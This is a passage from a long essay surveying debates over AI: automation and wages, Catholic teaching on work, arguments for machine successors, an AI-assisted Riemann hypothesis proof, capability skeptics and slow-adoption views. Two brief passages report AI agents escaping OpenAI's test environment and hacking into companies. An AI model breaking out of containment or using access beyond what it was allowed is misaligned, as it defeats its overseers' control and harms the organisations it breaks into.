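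An AI system could ask people what they want. With funding from OpenAI, the Meaning Alignment Institute used a chatbot to ask about 500 Americans how it should answer contentious moral questions. The chatbot kept asking why until it reached a value the person considered basic, such as following one's religion. Participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation, and the researchers assembled the votes into a map for training a model. About 89 percent of participants agreed that the process had represented their value fairly, even if others had outvoted it.

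The figure is impressive for a moral survey, but it measures whether people felt heard, and the system still framed the options. In one trial conversation, a parent described a son who hated his medication and was bored at school. The bot suggested talking to the doctor, then asked what a good school day would look like for him. The essay's author might have told a friend to take the boy out of the school, and doubts that a company afraid of bad headlines would let its product give that advice.

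The Amish approach has drawbacks. A community that can refuse telephones can also stop a teenager who wants one from having it, so the community gains agency partly by limiting its members' choices. The Amish can also do without many technologies because they live in a country whose hospitals and army use them. A nation that refused advanced AI would have no larger country to protect it in this way.

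### Dignity and work

Leo XIV's *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) is an encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, on "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence". According to the Holy See Press Office's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026), he signed it on May 15, exactly 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, his encyclical on the condition of industrial workers. The link was deliberate, as Leo XIV had told the cardinals soon after his election in 2025 that he chose his name partly because AI was bringing another industrial revolution, with new challenges to human dignity, justice and labor.

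*Rerum Novarum* taught that an employer owes a worker enough to live on, even if the worker has agreed to less. John Paul II added in *Laborem Exercens* (1981) that the value of work comes first from the person who does it and only then from the product. On that view, an automated factory that makes the same shoes has not replaced everything the shoemakers did.

Catholic teaching implies that machines can't take away anyone's dignity, even if they outperform people at everything. *Antiqua et Nova*, a Vatican note on AI from January 2025, bases a person's worth on being made in the image of God, not on skill or achievement. But people could still lose treatment that respects their dignity, including the chance to contribute to other people's lives. A reader who doesn't share the theology can accept this too, but needs another explanation of why contributing matters so much.

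The encyclical found admirers among American populists. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* describes a religious and populist wing that fears for workers, children and local communities. Senator Josh Hawley is a prominent member. Many members remember how quickly factory towns declined after the 1980s. Steve Bannon calls the future he fears "technofeudalism", in which rich technology interests rule over ordinary people. The group wants to limit the building of data centers and children's use of chatbots, but it is vague about jobs, because telling employers whom to keep is awkward for Republicans.

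Bernie Sanders, on the left, has no such inhibition. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) quotes his office's warning that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Sanders has also proposed a 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. He treats less work as a gain for workers as long as they keep the money, which leaves him much less to object to in an automated country. His proposal would not satisfy someone who thinks work is part of a good life, or Bannon, if his real objection is to living on terms that somebody else sets.

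Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, and the lost pay explains only part of the difference. In *Changing Identity: Retiring from Unemployment* (2014), the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed Germans who went straight from long unemployment into retirement. The retirees' daily lives hardly changed, yet their satisfaction rose markedly. Much of the misery of unemployment therefore seems to come from failing to do what others expect, and it would fade in a society where nobody expected anyone to work. This weakens the support that the misery appears to give the religious view of work. The study can't show how people who had never had a career would fare.

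### Complementing workers or replacing them

Economists who share the humanists' concern distinguish AI that augments workers from AI that replaces them. A technology augments workers if it makes their labor more valuable, as a better microscope does for a biologist. It replaces them if their employer can get the same result without them.

Erik Brynjolfsson argues in *The Turing Trap* (2022) that AI researchers have focused too much on imitating people. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had built machines to do all the work of their time. They would have had endless leisure, but also ancient medicine and no telephones, because most of the gains since then came from doing things nobody could do before. He also gives a more precise account of lost agency than most humanists do. Workers whom an employer needs can bargain or strike. Once machines replace them, they are caught in the trap of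 the title, because they depend on whoever owns the machines and no longer have the leverage to change that.

Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson think governments can steer technology toward augmenting workers. Cosmos Institute cites their example of the American tax system, which favors machines. Acemoglu and two other colleagues estimated in 2020 that the effective tax on labor was at least 25 percent, while the tax on equipment and software had fallen to about 5 percent. Suppose that, without taxes, a worker would cost $75 for a job and a machine would cost $90. At those tax rates, the worker costs the employer $100 and the machine about $95, so the employer buys the machine even though the worker would be cheaper without taxes.

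Automation of this kind can destroy jobs without making anyone much richer. Tawil uses the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four kiosks and one supervisor. Output per worker rises, but customers don't buy more groceries, and the other three cashiers have to look for other work. In the past, new kinds of work have usually made up for such losses. About 60 percent of American jobs in 2018 were in occupations that did not exist in 1940. But new kinds of work did little to help the hand-weavers of the early nineteenth century, whose wages and employment fell sharply once mechanized looms spread.

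Whether AI augments or replaces workers depends on the employer and the market as well as the machine. In a trial at Procter & Gamble, individual employees with AI matched teams without it at product design. The company could respond by developing more products or by shrinking the teams. If AI doubles what each person produces, employment will fall unless customers buy at least twice as much. The mix of tasks in a job also matters. The economist Alex Imas expects consultants to do relatively well, because when AI takes over their data analysis they can spend more time on their many other tasks. A truck driver has one main task, so little of the job remains once a machine can do it.

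Augmentation may also be temporary. For some years after computers overtook the best chess players, a person working with a computer could beat a computer alone. Then the programs improved until the human partner added nothing. Tax reform can remove an artificial reason to replace people, but it can't make them useful in jobs where they only hinder the work.

The economics writer Noah Smith thinks people could keep well-paid work even then, without any help from government. His argument relies on comparative advantage, the principle that everyone gains if each producer does what it is relatively best at. Suppose an hour of an AI system's time can either earn $1,000 designing drugs or provide ten lessons. Each lesson the AI gives then costs $100 in lost drug design. A human teacher who gives one lesson an hour can charge up to $100 for it, despite being ten times slower. In general, the highest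 hourly wage is

w = P · h/m

where P is what an hour of machine time can earn elsewhere, and h and m are the amounts of work that the human and the machine do in an hour.

The teacher's wage depends on P, the value of an hour of machine time. Smith expects machine time to stay valuable because chips, energy and land are limited. But if companies built so much computing power that another hour of it earned only $2, roughly what it costs to run, the teacher could charge at most 20 cents. Comparative advantage would still hold and the teacher would still have a job, but it wouldn't pay enough to live on.

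In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh worked out when this would happen. They rank tasks by complexity and let machines take over steadily more complex ones. If there is no limit to the complexity of the work people can do, and enough of it is very complex, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier, when automation frees workers faster than investment creates uses for them. These results are compatible with Smith's argument, but Smith and the two economists disagree about how scarce machine time will be and whether people will keep any work that machines can't do.

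Scarcity can also hurt people. If land and energy keep machine time expensive, the owners of the machines will bid for the same land and energy that people need for food and heating. The wage formula also leaves out jobs in which customers are paying for a human being. Tawil expects therapists and judges to be safe for now, partly because people prefer a person in such roles. That preference may not be reliable, since Weizenbaum's own secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk privately with his chatbot, ELIZA.

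Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all labor, accepts that wages may collapse. It expects rents, dividends and welfare payments to provide enough income to keep everyone out of poverty. That would address Sanders's concern if governments actually made the payments, but it would not address Brynjolfsson's, because people who live on payments they have no power to defend could lose them at the next election, or if elections ended.

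### Machine successors

Some technologists and philosophers reject the premise shared by all these arguments, that people should keep their place in the world. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants and would inherit the future much as ordinary children do.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably succeed humanity as it is now. He gave four reasons: no single authority decides for humanity, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time. He said people can choose to see these successors as offspring and be proud of them.

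Even if each step is right, the argument only predicts what will happen. Everyone will die too, but doctors still try to postpone death. In *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), the philosopher Derek Shiller gives a moral reason for replacing humans. He argues that people ought to provide a much better world for future generations if they can do so with little sacrifice. Because artificial beings could have far better lives than humans and the planet's resources are limited, he concludes that people should bring about their own extinction and leave those resources to artificial beings.

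Shiller's argument requires the successors to be conscious, since a machine that feels nothing doesn't have a good life. The philosopher David Chalmers has put the chance of conscious AI within a decade at 25 percent. The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks language models have no plausible path to consciousness, which he ties to the way a living body keeps itself going. If machines replaced people at Chalmers's odds, there would be a 75 percent chance that animals were the only conscious beings left. Later machines might be more likely to be conscious, but nobody yet has a test that could confirm it.

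Better evidence would not persuade every humanist. Bernard Williams argued in *The Human Prejudice* (2006) that loyalty to human beings is unlike racism, because people have no neutral standpoint outside human life from which to weigh themselves against other species. If happier and wiser aliens proposed to replace humanity for the greater good, he thought the right response would be to ask people whose side they were on. Moravec's comparison with children also partly undermines his own case. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but they raise those children in a shared way of life and would be horrified by a proposal to replace the children with better ones.

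Loyalty of this kind can justify refusing to be replaced, but not cruelty to a being that suffers, so Suleyman's slogan that "humans matter more than AI" needs care. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, a LessWrong post with the same title as his essay, calls the essay an honest attempt to think about the future but raises the concern that Suleyman will conclude that the treatment of digital minds raises no ethical questions. According to Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, he has since said he would consider rights for AI if he saw evidence that it was conscious.

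In 2017 Sam Altman wrote that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario", since it would put people and machines on one team. The New Atlantis compares the idea to the Borg, the *Star Trek* villains who absorb everyone they meet. The comparison is unfair to a person who freely chooses an implant, but it is fairer if everyone else has one and employers won't hire anyone without one.

### A proof that no person understands

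An AI system could prove a famous conjecture, and a computer could check every step, without any mathematician understanding why the result is true. This problem became pressing in November 2026, when AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed.

The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that such a result lacks something essential to a proof. They point out that for most of history, a person had to grasp the ideas that make a theorem true to prove it. Those ideas came out of existing mathematics, and other people could use them. A proof also gave readers a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because each reader could in principle check it alone.

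Mathematicians' proofs are full of gaps and small mistakes, however. The usual explanation for their reliability is that someone could always expand them into formal proofs, which spell out every inference so that a machine can check them. On this view, the formal proof is the ideal and the readable one is an approximation. De Toffoli and Duede want to reverse this. Now that AI produces many formal proofs, they think mathematicians should recognize that they have always wanted proofs they could share, understand and gain insight from.

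Their opponents can reply that a checked truth is valuable whether or not anyone understands the proof. Lowell Schoenfeld showed in 1976 that if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then for every x from 2,657 upward

|N(x) − li(x)| < √x · ln(x) / 8π

where N(x) is the number of primes up to x and li(x) is a standard estimate that is easy to compute. For x = 10⁴⁰, far beyond what anyone has counted, the estimate is then accurate to about one part in 300 quadrillion. The bound is now a theorem. A mathematician can use it, and the many other results that assumed the hypothesis, without having read a line of the proof.

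De Toffoli and Duede's point about trust is also weaker than their point about insight. They admit that mathematicians already rely on colleagues for results outside their own fields. A very patient person could also, in principle, check a formal proof line by line, and would then have a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone. That person might still have no idea why the theorem was true. It seems clearer to say that they lack insight than to deny that the theorem has a proof. Otherwise, an unchanged text could become a proof once somebody understood it.

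Mathematicians have been through a smaller version of this dispute. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem with a computer that checked too many cases for anyone to check by hand. The geometer William Thurston later wrote that the controversy reflected people's desire to understand the result as well as know it was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

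This wish gives humanists a good reason to ask for more work on explaining AI proofs, and to ask companies to cooperate with the people who would do it. The Leiden Declaration, a set of guidelines published by a group of researchers in June 2026, calls for open science and for affirming "the humanity of authorship", and many mathematicians think AI companies have ignored it. But the wish is hardly a reason to keep a correct proof unpublished until someone understands it, since publication gives people the chance to try.

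Unlike a theorem, a prison sentence can harm people who can't follow the reasoning behind it, and no proof checker can confirm that it is just. Someone has to understand the reasons for it to notice if they are bad, so the case for demanding understanding is much stronger in Weizenbaum's courtroom than in mathematics.

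## Skeptics who doubt what AI can do

Capability skeptics doubt that current kinds of AI can do the work done in courtrooms, hospitals and mathematics, or that they soon will. If the skeptics are right, investors are paying for something that won't arrive, legislators are writing rules for systems nobody knows how to build, and safety advocates fear the wrong thing. A person who shares this doubt can reach firm conclusions about AI policy without any view on justice, dignity or competition with China.

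The best-known skeptics make four different claims, although their critics tend to treat them as a single group. A result that refutes one claim may not affect the others.

### Four separate claims

Emily Bender, co-author of the "stochastic parrots" paper, holds that a language model strings together words and phrases from its training text without understanding what they mean. In 2020 she and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate one of them. The octopus manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to fight it off with some sticks, it cannot give useful advice. If Bender is right, models will fail on problems unlike anything in their training text. Correct answers to previously unsolved problems would count against her view, as long as the judge could not mistake fluent prose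 for a correct answer.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks deep learning models can't reason reliably by themselves. He wants to combine them with symbolic methods, which apply explicit rules to symbols as algebra does. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He expects models to keep making elementary mistakes if they are only made bigger, and a model that reasoned reliably without symbolic methods would prove him wrong.

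Yann LeCun argues that language models have no working model of the physical world. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, some 50 times the amount of text that companies then used to train the largest models. He had earlier said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that pushing a table also moves an object sitting on it. If language models could predict well what happens when things move, that would be evidence against his view.

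The physicist David Deutsch makes the most philosophical argument, following Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then criticize the guesses. In Cosmos Institute's summary, Deutsch thinks a language model can move fluently among things people have already written but can't make a conjecture that lies outside them. A new explanation from a model would refute this. In 2025 Sam Altman asked him whether he would be convinced by a model that worked out quantum gravity and could tell the story of how it did so, and Deutsch said yes.

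### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that the zeta function equals zero only at some well-understood points and at points whose real part is 1/2. The positions of these points determine how far the count of primes can differ from the usual estimate.

In August 2026 the Riemann hypothesis still looked beyond AI's reach. Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Anthropic's model Claude had made progress only on a related question. Anthropic described that result as an unintended by-product of asking for the full proof. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, with an approach that human mathematicians had pioneered. On October 6 it released hundreds of mathematical results at once. One of them showed that the zeros Riemann's hypothesis places at real part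 1/2 have real parts between 1/8 and 7/8.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had meanwhile been working with Claude for months. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his account in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof builds on Sergei Stepanov's argument for a simpler, related problem. That argument relies on a function that vanishes many times over at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this "multiplicity". Alpöge steered the work toward a setting where two ideas from a toy problem might combine, which led them to theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. A long chain of lifts could imitate multiplicity, and Claude suggested using √X lifts for a sum of length X. Near the end, Alpöge wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

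He announced the proof on November 20. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, because versions in ordinary prose ran to more than 250,000 pages. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on four grounds:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
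- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement and not an easier one.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also found that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra axiom to make the proof easier.

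It was reasonable to worry about the checkers themselves. AI models had become good at finding bugs in such software, and the computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that earlier bugs had let people prove that 0 = 1. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes a checker he had just built to deal with this problem. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, and it accepted Alpöge's.

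Hardly anyone had expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis so soon. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035 only days earlier, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the news to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Such uranium isn't yet a weapon, but he expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything with a definite test, including improving AI. The mathematician Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks the proof may be his field's "Move 37", a reference to the move by the program AlphaGo that astonished Go players in 2016.

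### What the proof does to the claims

If Bender's claim is about what language models can do, the proof counts heavily against it. Nobody had written the answer down, and fluent prose can't get an invalid proof past Lean. A defender could reply that Claude recombined existing mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. But human mathematicians recombine existing work too, and if recombination can settle a problem they failed to solve for 167 years, being limited to it doesn't restrict a model much. Bender can still maintain that a model has no intention to communicate and therefore means nothing by what it writes. That was always part of her view and no proof could refute it, but it doesn't predict which problems a model will fail to solve.

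Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed how much human help it needed. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, guided the work for months, and Marcus doubts that current AI could have done it alone. He seems to be right about this proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also reports that the proof seems to have required Alpöge's expertise, unlike other recent AI results. But most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt, so the need for guidance on the hardest problem doesn't show that models need it for original mathematics in general.

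It is also hard for outsiders to tell how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. The main evidence is a short note by Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and experts in the field can't follow its outline of the argument. One told Quanta that it "reads like it was written by an insane person".

Marcus is more convincing when he credits Lean and Mathlib, whose two million lines took hundreds of people years to write. A language model that proposes steps, paired with a symbolic program that rejects the bad ones, is close to the combination he has long recommended. He overstates Lean's role a little by calling it a "solving system", since its decisive job here was to check an argument that Alpöge and Claude had to find. But he sensibly concludes that success in mathematics may not carry over to medicine and business, which have nothing like Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved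 math’s most famous problem*, likewise thinks that models might solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

Deutsch's claim is harder to judge. In March Tao had said that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If so, the 17 million lines should contain one or the other. But two days after the announcement Marcus had heard of no new technique or concept, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to distill the ideas. Deutsch could also reply that Claude extended Stepanov's line of inquiry without starting one of its own, but that standard may be too strict. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem using a link to elliptic curves that other mathematicians had found, and nobody concludes from this that he was incapable of conjecture.

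### Learning unfamiliar games

A model might excel at mathematics because it has read so much of it, so the ARC Prize Foundation tries to measure how quickly a system learns something new. Its ARC-AGI-3 test, launched in March 2026, puts the player in simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline, so a model that finishes a game after hundreds of wasted moves still scores badly. People can solve all the games, but the best models initially scored below 1 percent.

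| | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, March 2026 | under 1% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that OpenAI owed its near-perfect September score to extra software called an adapter. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already given its side in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game where no leading model had got past the first level, its older GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could remember its own reasoning.

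OpenAI's argument is stronger, because neither setting gives the model any information about the games. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. The standard score is still fairer for comparing companies, and it rose from almost zero to 62.7 percent in six months.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median human on 96 percent of levels. Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, called this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was right that symbols would help. But OpenAI has revealed little about how Astra works, and if the ability emerged from ordinary training, it is evidence against his view that neural networks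 need separate symbolic machinery.

These games are flat puzzles, so they are weak evidence about the physical world LeCun has in mind. Chatbots have long been able to answer his question about the table. He can fairly reply that he was talking about text, and that companies now train models on images as well, which concedes part of his point. *FlowBench* (2026) is a harder test, with questions about where things in a scene will be after something moves. On questions about relations, such as which object is closer, GPT-6 Astra was right 94.2 percent of the time and people 87.2 percent. On questions with a distance threshold, such as how many objects are near another, the model was right 85.6 percent of the time and people 71.3 percent. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is rough, but models without any grasp of space would be unlikely to do this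 well.

LeCun also often points out that no robot can clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, which any ten-year-old can do. Aaronson thinks a technological singularity has already begun, but he admits that he still unloads his dishwasher himself.

### Simple questions and repeated tries

Models are much worse at some kinds of seeing. *HumanSightBench* (2026) gave eight models three tries at each of 2,876 visual questions. All eight failed every try on 16 percent of the questions, and on 62 percent of the counting questions. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures on another visual test by cause, and attributed 53 percent to perception, 41 percent to inferring things the picture didn't show directly, and only 5 percent to abstract reasoning. These results fit LeCun's doubts better than Marcus's.

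Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, looked for questions that people find easy and models get wrong. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and the researchers kept it only if at least three answered correctly. The final 544 questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants.

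The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then asked how often a model would get every version in a family right on all four tries, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The average fell to 86 percent. Errors of visual perception made up 73 percent of the wrong answers across all 18 models, and extra reasoning time helped far less with these than with text.

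If a model had an independent 97 percent chance of success on every try, it would get 16 in a row only 61 percent of the time, because 0.97¹⁶ is about 0.61. The actual figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster in particular families. The best models seem to have specific blind spots and to be fairly dependable elsewhere, which is better than scattered errors for a user who can find those blind spots.

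People scored 90.8 percent on the original questions, below the best models' single-try scores, even though the selection favored questions that people could answer. People didn't answer each question 16 times, so the exam doesn't show that they are more consistent than models. Still, the results show that a model can prove major theorems and misread a picture, as Marcus would expect.

LeCun has argued that errors of this sort doom long answers. If each word a model writes has a chance e of taking the answer off course for good, an answer of n words stays correct with probability

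(1 − e)ⁿ

By this formula, if each of the 17 million lines of the Riemann proof had a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal error, the whole proof would be sound about once in 24 million attempts. The formula fails here because it treats errors as permanent, whereas Lean rejects a faulty step and the model can try again. LeCun's worry applies more where no such checker exists, as with the coffee mugs.

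### Moving the goalposts

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) accuses skeptics of a "neverending shell game" in which they deny that AI will ever do something and then, once it has, say that nobody ever denied it and name another feat as the real test. He recalls that twenty years ago even his most skeptical colleagues would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and solved Millennium problems. By September 2026 both had happened. He describes his alarm as the skeptical position of 2006, updated honestly.

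Marcus is open to this charge. Häggström recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. After the proof, Marcus didn't mention the rebuke and instead cited a successful prediction from later that year that AI would do best where people can verify the answers. The complaint is less fair to skeptics as a group, because different people's predictions can look like one person's shifting position. Bender never offered a Millennium problem as her test, and LeCun has been asking for the same household robot for years.

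Changing a test can also be honest. In 1979 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1997 Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do almost nothing else. People who dropped chess as a test of intelligence had learned that it didn't measure general intelligence.

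Marcus's comparison of the Riemann proof to Deep Blue is weak because Deep Blue was built for chess, while Claude is a general model that people also use to write software and draft letters. Others suggested that the hypothesis must have been easier than mathematicians had believed. Häggström quotes Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, who granted the point but replied that far more efficient AI algorithms might then also be easier to find than expected.

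A skeptic who revises a claim fairly should admit that the old prediction failed and say in advance what would refute the new one. Marcus has done the second. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would master fewer than eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. As far as Marcus knew in September, AI had not mastered any. Two tasks, learning a new video game within hours and turning arbitrary published proofs into a form computers can check, now look much closer than they did when he made the bet.

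ARC Prize openly changes its test to keep it hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI", because the test is meant to measure the gap that remains. This is legitimate, but because the designers look for tasks that models fail, a low opening score on a new version doesn't show that progress has stalled. Kelly and colleagues did the same when they kept only questions that some model had got wrong. How long each test lasts is a better sign of progress. The first ARC test lasted about five years, and the third about six months if the adapter counts.

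### What would change if the skeptics were wrong

Marcus's doubt about what AI can do has clearer implications for investment than for regulation. If he became convinced that current AI could reason reliably in every field, he would have to give up much of his argument that the industry's enormous investments are unwarranted. But he might still support regulation, since he told the US Senate in 2023 that AI needed safety reviews before wide release, and a more capable system would need them at least as much.

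LeCun's doubts about language models affect both his research and his views on regulation. He has opposed rules on AI research partly because he thinks today's systems are nowhere near dangerous, and in 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to found a company that would build world models. If language models proved sufficient for advanced AI, he would lose his main reason for pursuing a different research program and one of his reasons for calling such rules premature. Bender would change far fewer of her views. She would still object to datasets that nobody can inspect and to who bears the burdens of large models, so on policy she belongs with the ethicists.

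Doubts about AI's reliability do little to reassure people who fear losing control of it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environment in July needed to be good at hacking, and they would have done the same harm to the companies they broke into even if they had made mistakes on simple tasks such as counting objects.

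## Skeptics who doubt how fast AI will change society

A person can accept that AI proved the Riemann hypothesis and still expect hospitals, courts and offices to change slowly. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the fullest statement of that view. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to redefine most work, but over decades, and they think people can stay in control throughout.

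### Four stages and what slows them

New AI methods change little by themselves. Companies have to turn them into products, people have to start using the products, and organizations have to rearrange their work to get the full benefit. In the slide presentation *AI as Normal Technology*, which shares the essay's title, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure and speed limits.

| Stage | Example from software | How to measure it | What slows it |
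|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | large language models | benchmarks | researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | a code editor with AI | trials of how much it helps professionals | unreliability and the details of real tasks |
| Early adoption | individuals making simple apps | surveys | learning, habits and safety |
| Adaptation | software tailored to each team | economic statistics | organizations, laws and norms |

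The product stage is slow wherever mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could master chess in hours by playing against itself because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. But a crash can kill someone, so companies had to expand testing gradually, which took over two decades. Test results can also be misleading. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, a medical software company, looked accurate in internal trials but then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

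Counting users instead of hours can make early adoption look faster than it is. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since, so these figures are useful mainly as an example of the measurement problem.

Adaptation is the slowest stage, and the evidence for this is historical. Factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric ones gained little at first. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. By then, owners had realized they could send electricity wherever they needed it, and they had rebuilt their factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan thinks the equivalent changes for AI have barely begun, even in software.

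Unlike electricity, AI can suggest a better factory floor plan. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organizations seldom lack a plan. American air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the problems caused by the delay in replacing it are obvious.

### Why a breakthrough need not speed things up

In September 2025 the two wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis. They had predicted that the later stages would stay slow even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly, not that capabilities would stop improving.

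Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how this can happen. If a share f of some work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

However large s gets, the factor can't exceed 1/(1 − f).

Software engineering is a hard test for the view that AI will change society slowly, because coding agents are good, engineers adopted them quickly and few regulations restrict their use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, divide the job into deciding what to build, executing it, and delivering a product that somebody tests, maintains and takes responsibility for. AI has shortened the execution stage. In his July keynote at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan estimated that execution makes up about a third of the work (transcript in AI as Normal Technology,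 *What will be left for us to work on?*, 2026). If he is right, even instant and perfect coding would make the whole job only 1.5 times as fast. Studies of how developers spend their time find that coding takes up 9 to 61 percent of it, so the job could become at most 1.1 to 2.6 times as fast.

The best data fit this account fairly well. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. If coding takes up a third of development time and becomes 2.8 times as fast, Amdahl's law predicts a 27 percent gain. The close match is partly luck, since more activity isn't the same as more speed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite what appears to be the same research for an eightfold rise in lines of code, and the same calculation with that figure gives a 41 percent gain. Downloads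 didn't rise to match the extra releases, so the benefit to users may be smaller still.

Narayanan and Kapoor also looked into companies that blamed AI for layoffs. The payments company Block cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026. Its founder cited AI, but the company had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was short of money. Snap cut about 1,000 jobs after an activist investor demanded savings. New York State asks companies that file notice of mass layoffs whether AI played a part. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

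The two acknowledge that layoffs are a poor measure anyway, because companies mostly adjust by hiring fewer people. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that employment of software engineers is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that lasted ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer of these jobs than there would have been without AI. AI may already have made the profession considerably harder to enter, even though it hasn't replaced software engineers.

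The prediction in their title ("won't") needs more support than the observation ("hasn't"). They argue that companies will always need people to make decisions and be accountable, however capable AI becomes. They reason that once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it to do the same, so the valuable human decisions move to a higher level. This is plausible for choosing what to build but less convincing for testing and maintenance, because one engineer could be accountable for far more code if AI checked it reliably.

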